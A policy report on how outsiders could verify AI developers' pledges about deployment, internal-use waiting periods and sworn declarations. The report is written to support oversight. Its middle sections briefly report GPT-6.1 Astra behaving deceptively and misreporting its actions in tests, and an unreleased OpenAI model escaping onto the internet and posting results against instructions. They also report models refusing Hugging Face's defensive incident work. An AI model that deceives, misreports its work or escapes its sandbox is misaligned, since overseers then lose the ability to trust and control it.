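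A restricted program can also grow until it is hard to tell from a general release. In April 2026 OpenAI introduced GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of GPT-5.4 that refuses fewer security requests. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models* describes the identity checks that users had to pass. According to TestingCatalog, OpenAI was expanding the program from a limited pilot to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. If anyone who proves their identity can join, the program differs from a general release only in requiring that proof. A drafter could set a maximum number of recipients and treat anything above it as general release.

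### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced the Mythos Preview model and its partner program in *Project Glasswing* (2026). It named 11 launch partners, including Apple, Google, JPMorganChase and Microsoft, and extended access to more than 40 other organizations that build or maintain critical software. The company said it did not plan to make the model generally available. According to TechSpot's *Anthropic launches powerful Fable 5 model publicly, while keeping Mythos restricted* (2026), the preview had gone to about 150 organizations by June.

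Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI had promised not to deploy any of the three models considered here. If Anthropic had promised "no general release" of Mythos Preview, it would have kept that promise, at least if Fable 5 counts as a different model. It would have broken a promise of "no deployment" some time before 7 April, because by its own account many partners had already been using the model for several weeks. During those weeks, an outsider who checked every public source might have found no evidence of this use.

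The program was also large enough to matter commercially. Anthropic offered participants up to $100 million in credits and set later prices at $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens. At those prices, the full $100 million would buy 800 billion output tokens. The partners include Google, Microsoft and Amazon, which also develop AI models, so a rival company might reasonably care more about this program than about a public launch.

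Anthropic's current hold does not rule out the same kind of program. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, quotes Amodei as writing that the company had "recently paused the general release of new frontier models" until it could improve its filters against misuse. His statement does not cover restricted deployment. It also gives no starting date for the hold, so Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, which came out on 9 November according to techtrenches.dev, may have preceded it.

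### GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in stages. On 1 September it announced that only a small group of testers would initially get the model's most advanced cybersecurity abilities. *OpenAI to limit access to Astra model's advanced cyber features* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the group included the US government and companies in an existing access program, and that OpenAI declined to name the organizations. *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (Axios, 2026) reports that OpenAI opened Astra to members of its Daybreak Access program on 3 September, with paying ChatGPT users and programmers to follow "in the coming days". OpenAI's launch announcement also listed Microsoft's and Amazon's cloud services.

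OpenAI would have broken a pledge of "no deployment" by 3 September at the latest, and a pledge of "no general release" a few days later if it kept to its schedule. A pledge to withhold only the dangerous abilities is harder to judge. OpenAI published test results for Astra with the access it planned to give trusted defenders, and noted that the results did not reflect the default version. Trusted defenders and ordinary users both use a model called Astra, but with different safeguards. A verifier would have to test what someone with an ordinary account can get the model to do, and repeat the test whenever OpenAI changed the safeguards.

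Of the three, GPT-6.1 Astra is the closest to a model that a company withheld. OpenAI planned to release it in ChatGPT and in Codex, its programming tool, but confirmed on 28 September that it had cancelled the launch (Mediafax, *OpenAI abandonează GPT-6.1 Astra înainte de lansare*). In tests, the model had behaved more deceptively than its predecessor and had not always accurately reported its actions. *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* (Moon, 2026) also attributes the decision to safety standards.

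Public evidence supports the conclusion that OpenAI did not make GPT-6.1 Astra generally available as planned. It doesn't show that OpenAI never deployed the model, because the company's announcement was about a product launch, and it could have given the model to a partner or an agency without one. A pledge not to release this model would leave OpenAI free to train it further and sell the result under a new number, unless the pledge also covered models derived from it.

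### Government and military users

Access for governments, especially their armed forces and intelligence agencies, is the hardest kind of restricted deployment to rule out. Outsiders learned of Claude Gov, a set of models for American national security customers, because Anthropic chose to announce it in June 2025. Anthropic said then that agencies were already using the models on classified work.

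Ordinary sources of evidence are weak when a model may have been released to a government agency for classified work. The contract may be secret, and employees who know about it can go to prison for revealing it. American freedom-of-information law lets agencies withhold classified documents and protects companies' trade secrets. If the agency runs the model on its own isolated network, the developer's usage logs won't record what the agency does with it. An inspector with access to the rest of the company's facilities may still lack the security clearance to enter the rooms used for classified work.

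The law may not require anyone to disclose such a deployment either. The European Union's AI Act normally applies when a company supplies an AI system for use in the EU, even for free. But Article 2 excludes systems supplied or used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes". The exclusion ends if somebody also uses the system for civilian purposes or ordinary policing. To enforce that limit, a regulator would need to know how the military customer used the system, and the exclusion makes that information hard to get. A company could therefore comply fully with the Act while giving a withheld model to an army.

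A developer's customer may also be its regulator. The US government was among Astra's testers in September. Fudan University's *Restricted Anthropic Frontier Models and Its AI Governance Framework* (2026) reports that in June the US Department of Commerce ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign users' access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Johnson reports that Amodei would let a federal center determine when a pause in training or deployment is warranted. The same government could then be using a model while deciding whether its developer had to withhold it from everyone else. It might do both honestly, but it would have a reason to interpret "no deployment" as not covering its own use.

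For a foreign government, this is probably the most important exception. China would have little interest in an American promise to keep a model from the public if the American military could use it. Anthropic said in its April announcement that it was continuing to discuss Mythos Preview's "offensive and defensive cyber capabilities" with US officials. That doesn't show whether any agency used the model for attacks.

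### The case for early access

A complete ban on deployment would close these gaps, but it would also stop defenders from preparing. A model that can find software flaws is useful to both attackers and defenders, and the flaws exist whether or not the company releases the model. AI Frontiers' *The Hidden AI Frontier* (2025) proposes using the time before a public release as an "adaptation buffer", in which security firms repair weaknesses the new model can find.

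Mythos Preview provides some evidence that this works. Anthropic reported that the model had found thousands of previously unknown flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years. Another was in a line of FFmpeg, a widely used video program, that automated tools had tested five million times without detecting it. Maintainers had fixed both flaws by the time of the announcement. Partners had 63 more days to look for others before Fable 5 reached the public, although many flaws would have taken longer to fix.

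Speed matters because attackers can write attacks on flaws that are already public. Axios reports that Mythos took 31 minutes to write an attack on a known flaw in the core of Windows. If such a model were available to everyone, a company that takes a month to repair flaws would be exposed for most of that month.

Defenders may also need a version of a model that ordinary customers can't have. Forlini reports that when Hugging Face was attacked in July, it tried to use Anthropic's models to respond, but they refused, and it turned to an open Chinese model instead. A model that refuses fewer requests would have been more useful to Hugging Face, but it would also be more dangerous if released to everyone.

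Restricted access doesn't guarantee that only defenders benefit. An unauthorized group gained access to Mythos on the day Anthropic announced it, according to techtrenches.dev. Each additional partner adds accounts and employees through which the model could leak. These risks are a reason to limit the number of partners, but the repairs to OpenBSD and FFmpeg suggest that some should have access. A pledge of "no deployment except to these recipients, for this purpose" would preserve most of the benefit and give the verifier something definite to check.

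### Checking the list of recipients

The pledge must first define deployment. A workable definition is that a model is deployed if anyone outside the company can send it requests, receive its outputs directly or hold a copy of its weights. This covers free trials and access through another company's product. It would also cover outside safety evaluators, so the pledge should name them in its list of permitted recipients. If the list named only an access tier, the company could add recipients without amending the pledge. Anthropic, for example, moved members of its partner program into one of three access tiers on 6 October.

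The company would then keep a confidential register listing each recipient, the fingerprint of the model, the permitted purpose, the start and end dates, and the machines on which the model runs. The company could publish a hash of the register every day, so that it could not add or remove names later without detection. Anthropic already does something similar with unpatched software flaws, publishing a hash of the details and promising to reveal them after the flaw is fixed. The verifier would see the names in the register, while the public would see only the hash and perhaps the number of recipients.

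An auditor can look for recipients missing from the register by comparing it with contracts, invoices and usage records. Mythos Preview was to be available through Anthropic's own interface and three cloud services, run by Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which means much of the evidence would be outside Anthropic's control. Suppose the withheld model generated 1,000 billion tokens in a month, of which listed recipients account for 940 billion and the company's own staff for 50 billion. The remaining 10 billion would be worth $1.25 million at the Mythos price, and could be the usage of a substantial unlisted customer. The comparison fails if the company has handed over the weights, because the recipient can then run the model without creating any record at the company or its cloud providers.

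The auditor should also ask recipients directly, as financial auditors ask a company's banks to confirm its balances. This has to include likely customers who are not on the list of recipients, since asking only those listed would not reveal a missing one. Suppose the company secretly gave the model to three of 200 such unlisted organizations, and each would independently have a 50% chance of admitting it if asked. Asking 40 of the 200 at random would expose the deployment about 27% of the time. Asking all 200 would expose it 88% of the time, and a letter costs little. Confidentiality clauses could forbid honest answers, so contracts would have to permit them. The answers would be more credible if signers faced penalties for false ones.

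These methods need a separate arrangement for classified recipients, who may be legally unable to answer. A cleared inspector, or a legislative committee that oversees the intelligence agencies, could examine the secret entries and publish only how many there were. That might satisfy a domestic rival such as OpenAI or Anthropic. But a foreign government would have to trust officials of the country whose military benefited from the omission, and might have no independent check except its own intelligence agencies. If the two governments cannot agree on access to classified users, the promise should openly exclude those users, and any finding of compliance should cover only civilian recipients.

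## Checking that a model is not used inside the company

A company can use a new model for its own research without giving any outsider access to it. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, list the ways outsiders learn about a released model, including users' reports, researchers' tests, news coverage and scrutiny by competitors. Internal use produces none of these, so outsiders know only what the company chooses to tell them.

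Claude Mythos Preview was available inside Anthropic for at least six weeks before its announcement, according to *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, a guide by Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues from the think tank IAPS. Anthropic announced the model on 7 April 2026, so staff had it by 24 February at the latest. A 14-day wait starting that day would have ended on 10 March, four weeks before the announcement.

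METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) argues that regulators should not treat a model as safe just because its developer has not released it. Employees could misuse the model, it could act against its developer's wishes, or a thief could steal its weights. The internal version may also be more dangerous than the one customers get. Kwon and Casper note that developers often use "helpful-only" models, which comply with any request, and may let these models edit the company's code or start training runs.

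### Signs that reach outsiders

The main effect of secret internal use may be to speed up the company's research. METR spent 11 weeks inside Anthropic in 2026 to measure this effect. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that METR estimated the company's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. Tech Trenches adds that the plausible range was 1.3 to 3 times, and that METR attributed about 80% of the speedup to Anthropic's own use of AI.

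An estimate this rough could not reveal that a company had broken a 14-day wait. Suppose the forbidden model makes research 20% faster than the best permitted one. Using it for the whole 14 days would gain the company 2.8 days of progress, which is too small to detect with a measurement that cannot distinguish a 1.3-times speedup from a 3-times speedup. Even a large and sudden speedup would not show that the company had used the forbidden model, because permitted models, more chips or better ideas can also speed up research.

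Accidents sometimes show outsiders more clearly that a company is using an unreleased model. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that one such model had broken out onto the internet and posted its test results on GitHub, a site for sharing code, despite instructions to keep them private. Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why* describes this case and the attack on Hugging Face, which OpenAI attributed to its models a day after that disclosure. Both incidents revealed that OpenAI was running unreleased models, but not whether its researchers were using them to build the next ones.

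### Waiting rules

Only one proposal in the table below has a shorter wait than Anthropic's 14 days, and it would start at ten days. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) proposes that a company file a hash of each checkpoint with an auditor and count the wait from the filing date. The post also quotes a much stricter rule from the AI Futures Project, which would allow only models at least nine months old to do or assist AI research. Brinton's *If it's not safe for the public* would let companies use only publicly released models for internal research, regardless of their age.

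| Rule | Length of the wait | When it starts | What the company may not do in the meantime |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's own rule | 14 days | End of training | Use the model for research meant to make future models more capable |
| Amodei's proposed law | 60 to 90 days | End of training | Use the model for internal AI research |
| annawang's proposal | 10 days, perhaps rising to 90 | Filing of the hash | Use the model for anything except safety testing |
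| AI Futures Project's rule | Nine months | When the company trained the model | Use the model to do or assist AI research |
| Brinton's proposal | Until public release | Not applicable | Use the model for internal research |

Most of these rules require someone to judge what each use was for. But under annawang's wording, an engineer who used the new model to write billing software would break the rule, and the verifier would not have to judge whether the software helped research.

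Brinton's rule makes it easy to tell which models researchers may use, because anyone can see which ones the company has released. Using METR's data, Brinton found that Anthropic's best internal model was on average about five points ahead of its best public one on a capability index between late February and late September. The rule would also close this gap. But it would give a company a reason to release a model early so that its own researchers could use it. If the company had also promised not to release the model, it would have to leave the model unused.

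The nine-month rule would slow research the most. On 1 December 2026, researchers could have used only models trained by 1 March, which might just have included an early version of Mythos Preview. The shorter waits have less effect because researchers can keep using the best model that has completed its wait, which is only slightly behind the newest one. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, applied the rules to the AI Futures Project's model of AI progress. In that model, a 14-day wait delayed superintelligence by 37 days and a 60-day wait delayed it by 126. Lifland's lower figures, about two weeks and two months, were for an earlier milestone, the full automation of AI research.

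A wait also gives testers time to find problems before the company starts using the model. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI says that at least 20 business days are appropriate for most evaluations of the most serious risks, according to miclchen's *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*. A 14-day wait contains only ten business days. A 60-day wait would be long enough, though annawang expects testers to need longer as models develop problems that appear only over long tasks or in large groups of agents.

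### What a filed hash proves

Under annawang's proposal, the company sends the auditor a hash of the checkpoint's weights. When the model later goes into use, the auditor can recompute the hash from the copy on the company's servers. If the two match, the weights existed when the company sent the hash, because nobody could have calculated it without them. This prevents the company from finishing a model in March and claiming that its wait began in February.

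However, the hash does not show when the company made the weights, whether anyone used them before the filing, or whether other checkpoints existed. The company could have had the weights for months before filing. It could also file one checkpoint, save another an hour later, and secretly give the second to its researchers.

*Safety Cases We Can Check Together* (Tang, 2026) describes a similar weakness in published safety tests. Outsiders cannot confirm that the developer tested the same system they are using, or that the record of the test is complete. An auditor who can recompute the system's hash can check whether it is the same system, but the hash cannot show that the record is complete.

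An honest company has a reason to file a checkpoint promptly, because the checkpoint can't complete the wait unless it is filed, but a company that intends to use a checkpoint secretly has no such reason. Filing therefore makes open use easy to check, while secret use still has to be discovered another way.

Companies can also update their internal models continuously, and each update produces a new hash. If the time an old version had waited counted towards a new version's wait, a company could file a weak early checkpoint and start using the finished model as soon as it was ready. annawang would prevent this by making each checkpoint wait separately. Training could continue, but researchers would only use versions at least as old as the minimum wait, such as 10 days. annawang would not pause training, because during a pause developers might set aside fewer checkpoints for testing, and they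 would have better algorithms ready when training resumed.

The proposal covers a whole family of models once any checkpoint in the family is "substantially more capable" than the last model to complete its wait. Deciding whether a checkpoint meets that threshold again requires a judgment about capability. A company that wrongly claimed an exemption would face a penalty, but annawang has not decided how large.

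### Testing a 14-day rule

Tech Trenches points out that Amodei's essay does not say that anyone checks the 14 days, records which jobs used the new model, or publishes such a record. A job is one task that a person or program sends to the model. The following example, with invented numbers, shows how a verifier could check the 14 days. Suppose a company finishes training a model on 1 March and promises not to use it for capabilities research before 15 March, but may use it for safety research.

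1. The verifier lists the checkpoints. The training program saved one every 1,000 steps during a run of 60,000 steps, so there should be 60. The company filed 57 hashes, and has to explain what happened to the other three. It also has to list versions it made by further training, such as a helpful-only one.
2. The verifier matches the list to the access logs. Each server records the hash of any model it loads and the sender of each job. A hash that is missing from the list would be evidence of an undeclared checkpoint. The logs show that 50,000 jobs used the new model during the 14 days, and the company says that all of them were safety research.
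3. The verifier draws a random sample of 400 jobs and adds the largest ones. If ten long jobs produced a third of the model's output, the verifier should read all ten, because one long job can contribute more to research than thousands of short questions.
4. Reviewers read the prompt and the program behind each job, find out where the output went, and classify the job as safety or capabilities research.
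5. The company explains the jobs that it thinks the reviewers have misclassified, and a named evaluator rules within three days. Until then, nobody at the company may build on the output of those jobs.

The first two steps depend on complete logs. Some companies already collect much of the necessary information. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) states that the company monitors all internal deployments in which a model uses tools, such as programs or web browsers. This monitoring would miss an engineer who only asked the model for advice. Mathur reports that Anthropic has set up highly restricted computing clusters for running its most sensitive models. If the new weights never left such a cluster, the verifier would have far fewer machines to check.

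The log also has to trace each job to its origin. Kwon and Casper describe systems in which one AI model selects which others to call. In such a system, a researcher could give a task to an old, permitted model, which could pass the hardest part to the new model even if the researcher never opened the new model.

The promise also has to define internal use, because companies use their own terms for it. OpenAI, for example, separates a research stage, in which it trains, tests and uses models in isolated environments, from "internal deployment", in which employees use them for practical work. If OpenAI promised only to delay internal deployment, its researchers could keep using the model in the isolated environments.

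### When classification errors exceed the breach

Reviewers will misclassify some jobs, because a job can both test the model and put it to use. Suppose safety researchers ask the new model to make a training program run faster, to find out whether it could dangerously speed up AI development. If the model succeeds, the company also gets a faster training program.

Suppose reviewers wrongly flag 5% of safety jobs as capabilities research and miss 20% of real capabilities jobs. The verifier is looking for a breach of 500 jobs, or 1% of the total. In a random sample of 400, the reviewers would flag about 20 jobs at an honest company and 23 at a cheating one. Chance alone would often change the count by more than three.

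Reading all 50,000 jobs removes the sampling error, but not the reviewers' mistakes:

| | Honest company | Company with 500 forbidden jobs |
|---|---|---|
| Safety jobs wrongly flagged | 2,500 | 2,475 |
| Capabilities jobs correctly flagged | 0 | 400 |
| Total flagged | 2,500 | 2,875 |

The false flags outnumber the correct ones by about six to one. The verifier could still detect the breach from the total if it knew that reviewers wrongly flag exactly 5% of safety jobs. But if it knows only that the rate is between 4% and 6%, an honest company could have from 2,000 to 3,000 flags, so a total of 2,875 would not prove a breach.

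If *f* is the share of jobs that are forbidden, *m* the share of those that reviewers miss, and *e* the share of safety jobs they wrongly flag, then:

- Share of jobs flagged = *e* + *f*(1 − *m* − *e*)

With the numbers above, this is 0.05 + 0.75*f*. The total would exceed what an honest company could produce only if *f* were above 1.3%, or about 670 jobs. Uncertainty about the reviewers would hide a smaller breach.

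The verifier could measure *e* more precisely by giving the reviewers jobs whose purpose is known. Even estimating it to within one percentage point would take about 1,800 such jobs, and experts might disagree about the correct answers.

A second group of reviewers would help more. Suppose they looked only at the flagged jobs, and upheld 10% of the false flags and 90% of the correct ones. About 250 flags would remain at the honest company and 610 at the cheating one, probably a large enough difference to justify an accusation. But this assumes the second group makes different mistakes from the first. Both groups might misjudge a job like the one that speeds up a training program, because the job itself is hard to judge.

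Reducing the number of jobs that need a judgment would be better. The company could register its safety tests before the wait begins, and the verifier could read each test program once. If registered programs sent 48,000 of the 50,000 jobs, the reviewers would have only 2,000 to classify. They would flag about 100 jobs at the honest company and about 475 at the cheating one, if all 500 forbidden jobs were among its 2,000. Even with the uncertainty about *e*, the honest company would have no more than 120 flagged jobs.

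A cheating company would then try to hide its research inside a registered test. The verifier can prevent some of this by checking that the test program's hash has not changed and that its results stay in a sealed store until the wait ends. The safety researchers could learn whether the model had produced a faster training program, but nobody could use that program before 15 March.

### What the law required in late 2026

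None of the laws that Kwon and Casper compared makes a company wait before using its own model. The laws do require reports and risk plans, which could give a verifier some supporting evidence. The comparison covers the rules as of January 2026, including a bill in the US Congress, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act (AIREA).

| Law or bill | What it provides on internal use | What it leaves open |
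|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and code of practice | The Act exempts research, but counts a company's "own use" of a system as putting it into service. The code asks signatories to manage risks throughout a model's life. | Where research ends and own use begins |
| California's SB 53 | Quarterly summaries of internal use; incident reports within 15 days | What counts as using a model "extensively"; whether the summaries are true |
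| New York's RAISE Act | Similar summaries; incident reports within 72 hours; developers must register | Which models a registered developer has |
| AIREA | Regulators could request code, data and weights | Enforcement against models that never leave the company |

The New York law takes effect on 1 January 2027. As Kwon and Casper read the two state laws, neither includes an independent check of what companies report.

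The reports can also come too late. A company that broke a 14-day wait just after filing one quarterly summary would not owe another for about three months. That next summary would cover risks, and the company might not have to disclose which employees used which checkpoint on which day.

Maheshwari and colleagues read SB 53, the RAISE Act and the EU code as all requiring companies to report on the risks of internal use, including their safeguards and any remaining danger, and they offer one format for all three. Kwon and Casper, however, think the EU code requires only general policy documents for models that stay inside the company. A verifier who expects to rely on European reports should first find out which reading the regulator accepts.

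Under the IAPS format, a company would write a new report whenever it started using a substantially more capable or riskier model internally. These reports would suit a waiting rule better than quarterly summaries would, because each would cover a particular model and could include the model's hash and the date of first use.

*What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, a paper for the 2026 ICML machine learning conference, sorts the information to disclose into capabilities, usage, safety measures and governance. If a company is required to wait before using a model internally, the capabilities section would help a verifier determine whether the rule covers the model, and the usage section could show whether employees had already started using it. The governance section could name the person who approved that use, so the verifier would know whom to question.

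Such a report is still the company's own account. Zvi claims that Anthropic wrote one safety framework to satisfy SB 53 while keeping a separate one for its real decisions. Amodei's proposed law would go further than reports by letting regulators block a company from using a model internally.

### Secrecy and burden

Developers have good reason to protect their job logs. A prompt from an AI researcher may contain an unpublished training method, and a month of prompts could reveal the company's whole research plan. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative about Anthropic's research speed, according to Tech Trenches. thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* describes OpenAI's agreement with Apollo Research, an outside evaluator that will report on OpenAI's internal deployment. Under the agreement, OpenAI can ask Apollo to leave confidential information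 out of the report, but not just because a finding is unfavorable.

One reply is that much of the test can be done without revealing secrets. Hashes, dates and the number of jobs reveal little about how a model works. Reviewers could read the jobs on the company's premises and take away only the totals. The ICML paper discusses how to reduce the risks of each kind of disclosure, and distinguishes public documents from private reports to regulators. Maheshwari and colleagues likewise propose giving regulators most information about threats from employees in confidence.

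That doesn't fully answer the objection, because someone has to read a job to classify it. But the company can decide how many jobs outsiders have to read. If it runs only registered tests during the wait, they need to see very few. If it wants a broad exemption for safety research, it should expect to show them much more of that research.

Developers also worry about falling behind. Anthropic warned in its stock-market filing that safety measures could slow its progress relative to competitors and reduce revenue. Researchers could keep using the previous model during a wait, which would limit the setback, but Gould and Bostock's results suggest the total delay would still be longer than the wait. A law that applied to every leading company in a country would remove most of the disadvantage against domestic competitors, but not against foreign ones.

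Compliance could burden small companies more than large ones. Tech Trenches argues that Anthropic can easily afford the tests, evaluators and waiting periods in Amodei's proposal, while a company trying to catch up would face the same costs with much less money. annawang's version requires no wait for models below a set level of capability, and Amodei's law would cover only companies at or near the frontier. These limits would spare most small developers, but not a challenger about to reach the frontier.

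Waiting could also do harm in an emergency. Suppose a model is attacking other companies' computers, and its developer has just trained a corrected version that could help stop it. annawang would let the auditor approve early use of one named checkpoint for that incident only, and a public body would later confirm or revoke the permission. The verifier could then check the log for any job that used the checkpoint for something else.

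## Sworn declarations and personal liability

Even a careful check of a company's job logs depends on somebody's assurance that the logs are complete. A sworn declaration makes a named person responsible for that assurance. A company that trains a model in secret can also lie about it, so the declaration doesn't reveal a breach. But without one, executives who know of a forbidden training run can protect themselves by saying nothing, which is seldom a crime. If they are required to sign a denial, they must either lie in a sworn statement or refuse to sign.

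The signer also has a reason to question people inside the company before signing. If there has been a forbidden run, engineers asked to confirm in writing that there hasn't been one have a reason to refuse, because they would be taking a legal risk to keep a secret that mostly benefits other people. If 20 people know about the run and each has a 1% chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one does is only 18%. If all 20 must also sign a false statement and each has a 5% chance of refusing, the chance of at least one refusal is 64%. Refusals only help the verifier if it learns about them, so the company should hand over the list of people it asked as well as the signatures.

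Liability has to be personal because the signer gets only a small part of what the company gains. If a breach is worth $1 billion to the company and the signer owns 0.1% of the company, the signer gains $1 million. A personal fine of $5 million outweighs that gain if the chance of having to pay it is above 20%. The company might find a way to reimburse the fine, but it can't take on a prison sentence in the signer's place.

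A signature alone is weak evidence of compliance. If 98% of honest companies and 80% of cheating ones would sign, a signed declaration lowers a 10% estimated probability of cheating only to about 8%, while a refusal raises it to 53%.

### Who signs, and what they have to do first

The chief executive should sign the declaration, because nobody else can order every department to answer. Whoever allocates the company's chips should also sign, because a large run can't start without an allocation. If the company rents its computers, an officer of each cloud provider should sign for that provider's machines.

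A named manager below the chief executive should sign a certificate for each declared cluster. The verifier can compare the certificates with the list of declared computers to find any cluster without a signer. This check would miss a secret data center because it wouldn't be on the list, so the chief executive has to declare separately that the company used no computers outside the list.

The declaration should cover a period that has already ended, because a statement about the future is a promise, which is a lie only if the signer never meant to keep it. For a six-week pause, the company could file a declaration every week and a final one for the whole period. For a 14-day wait, the declaration would be signed on day 15.

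The inquiry before signing matters most. A declaration is better if it lists the steps the signer took, such as reading the chip-allocation records for the period, comparing them with the power bills and questioning each cluster manager. If it says only that the signer "made reasonable inquiries", the signer decides what was reasonable. A verifier can check each listed step, so a signer who skipped one has made a false statement even if nobody can prove that the signer knew about the forbidden run.

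A signer may discover only later that a declaration was false. The declaration should therefore require signers to correct errors within a few days of discovering them, with a lighter penalty for those who do. Otherwise, someone who signs in January and finds a forbidden training run in February has a strong incentive to keep quiet.

The drafter also has to decide what a signer must have known to be punished. Punishing only signers who knew the statement was false protects honest people whose staff deceived them, but it rewards signers for staying ignorant. Punishing every false statement, whatever the signer knew, might leave nobody willing to sign. A compromise is to reserve prison for deliberate lies and impose a civil penalty on any signer of a false declaration who can't show that they made a proper inquiry.

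### A sample declaration and its weak words

A company's lawyers might offer something like this:

> To the best of my knowledge, the company did not conduct any frontier training run above 10²⁵ operations during the pause. I declare this under penalty of perjury.

Nearly every phrase in it gives the signer a way out.

| Weak words | How the signer could use them | Stronger wording |
|---|---|---|
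| "To the best of my knowledge" | Ask nobody | "I took the steps listed in Annex A, and found no such work" |
| "the company" | Give the job to a subsidiary or partner | "the company, its subsidiaries and anyone working for them" |
| "frontier training run" | Call the run an experiment, or split it up | "more than 10²⁵ operations to change the weights of any one model, counting work on the versions it grew from" |
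| "during the pause" | Dispute when the pause began | "from 00:00 UTC on 1 December 2026 to 00:00 UTC on 15 January 2027" |
| "under penalty of perjury" | Rely on the lack of any law that provides for the declaration | "I submit this to [the agency] under [the law that requires it]" |

The stronger wording still leaves a loophole in the phrase "working for them". A partner that trains a model independently and later licenses it to the company was arguably not working for the company at the time. The declaration could also state that the company has not agreed to acquire any model that anyone else trained during the period.

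### The Sarbanes-Oxley Act

The main precedent is the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which the US Congress passed in 2002 after accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom. Executives of failed companies had claimed not to know what was in their companies' accounts, so two sections of the Act require chief executives and chief financial officers to sign statements certifying their companies' financial reports.

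Section 302 requires the chief executive and chief financial officer to certify every quarterly and annual report. They state that they have reviewed the report and that, to their knowledge, it contains no untrue statement of a material fact and no misleading omission. A fact is material if a reasonable investor would consider it important. They also accept responsibility for the company's internal controls and confirm that they designed those controls to bring important information to their attention. They must tell the auditors about any fraud involving employees with a significant role in the controls. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American stock markets, can sue over a false certificate, but section 302 carries no criminal penalty of its own.

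Section 906 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act requires a second certificate, stating that the report complies with the law and fairly presents the company's finances. An officer who signs it knowing that this is untrue faces up to $1 million in fines and ten years in prison. If the officer does so "willfully", the maximum rises to $5 million and 20 years. The statute doesn't explain how a knowing false certificate differs from a willful one, a drafting mistake that an AI law could easily avoid.

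### The acquittal of Richard Scrushy

Richard Scrushy, who founded and ran the hospital company HealthSouth, was the first chief executive charged under the Act. HealthSouth had overstated its earnings by about $2.7 billion. Fifteen former executives pleaded guilty, including all five former chief financial officers, and several testified that Scrushy had directed the fraud. His lawyers argued that these witnesses had deceived him and were lying to reduce their sentences. In June 2005 an Alabama jury acquitted him on all 36 counts, including false certification.

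Scrushy's signature proved that he had vouched for the accounts, but prosecutors still had to prove that he knew they were false, and the certificate did not make that easier. An AI executive could likewise deny knowing about a forbidden training run, probably with more success, because few chief executives read computer logs.

The requirement had more effect on his subordinates. Weston Smith, one of the finance chiefs, later testified that he had balked at certifying the accounts in August 2002 and signed only after his colleagues persuaded him. The following March he went to the authorities, and the fraud collapsed. Smith and another finance chief, William Owens, pleaded guilty to charges that included false certification. The requirement to sign seems to have helped expose the fraud, but only seven months after Smith first hesitated, long after a six-week pause would have ended.

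In 2009, however, a judge in a shareholders' civil suit, where the standard of proof is lower than in a criminal trial, ordered Scrushy to pay about $2.9 billion.

### Whether certification changed reporting

Researchers have found that sworn certification has modest effects. In the summer of 2002, just before the Act took effect, the SEC ordered the heads of 947 large companies to swear that their recent accounts were accurate. *Is CEO Certification of Earnings Numbers Value-Relevant?* (Bhattacharya, Groznik and Haslem, 2007) compared companies that certified on time with those that didn't, and found no real difference in how their shares traded. Investors apparently learned little from the certifications, perhaps because they already knew which companies were in trouble.

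*Real and Accrual-Based Earnings Management in the Pre- and Post-Sarbanes-Oxley Periods* (Cohen, Dey and Lys, 2008) found that companies manipulated their bookkeeping less after the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, but did more to improve their reported results through business decisions, such as cutting research spending or offering discounts to bring sales forward. Those decisions are usually legal, and executives did not have to certify that they had avoided them. AI developers who had to swear that they had done no pretraining could likewise move their effort into reinforcement learning.

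Neither result isolates the effect of the signature, because the same Act also tightened auditing and internal controls, and companies had just seen Enron collapse. Convictions don't settle the matter either, because prosecutors have rarely used section 906, and mostly alongside ordinary fraud charges. That rarity could mean that the threat works or that the offense is hard to prove.

### Lying to the federal government

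A separate law, Section 1001 of the federal criminal code, covers false statements to the government whether or not they are sworn. It punishes anyone who "knowingly and willfully" makes a materially false statement, or conceals a material fact by a trick or scheme, in a matter within the federal government's jurisdiction. The maximum sentence is normally five years.

This law could apply to a declaration about AI training if the company filed it with an agency that had authority over the subject. It would not normally cover a blog post or a letter to a rival. Perjury is narrower because it applies only where the law requires or permits a sworn statement, so a company can't bring a press release under perjury law by adding the word "perjury" to it.

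### What the AI laws add

California's SB 53 prohibits AI developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their frontier models or how they manage it. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million also may not mislead the public about whether they are following their published safety frameworks. Statements that were reasonable in the circumstances and made in good faith are exempt. New York's RAISE Act will also penalize false statements from 1 January 2027.

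| Law or agreement | Who is liable for a false statement | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Sarbanes-Oxley, section 906 | The chief executive and chief financial officer | $5 million and 20 years in prison |
| Section 1001 | Any person or company | Five years in prison, plus a fine |
| SB 53 | A large developer | $1 million per violation |
| RAISE Act | A large developer | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
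| White House accord | Nobody | None |

The two state laws penalize the company, so executives face no personal liability under them. The penalties are also small relative to a large developer's revenue. Anthropic took in $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026 (thezvi, *Anthropic Files Its S-1*), or about $1 million every eight minutes.

Under SB 53, a large developer that fails to follow its own framework breaks the law, so it could make a pause enforceable by writing it into the framework. It could later remove the pause, but it would have to publish the change and its reasons within 30 days. The false-statement rule should extend to the internal-use reports that Maheshwari and colleagues describe.

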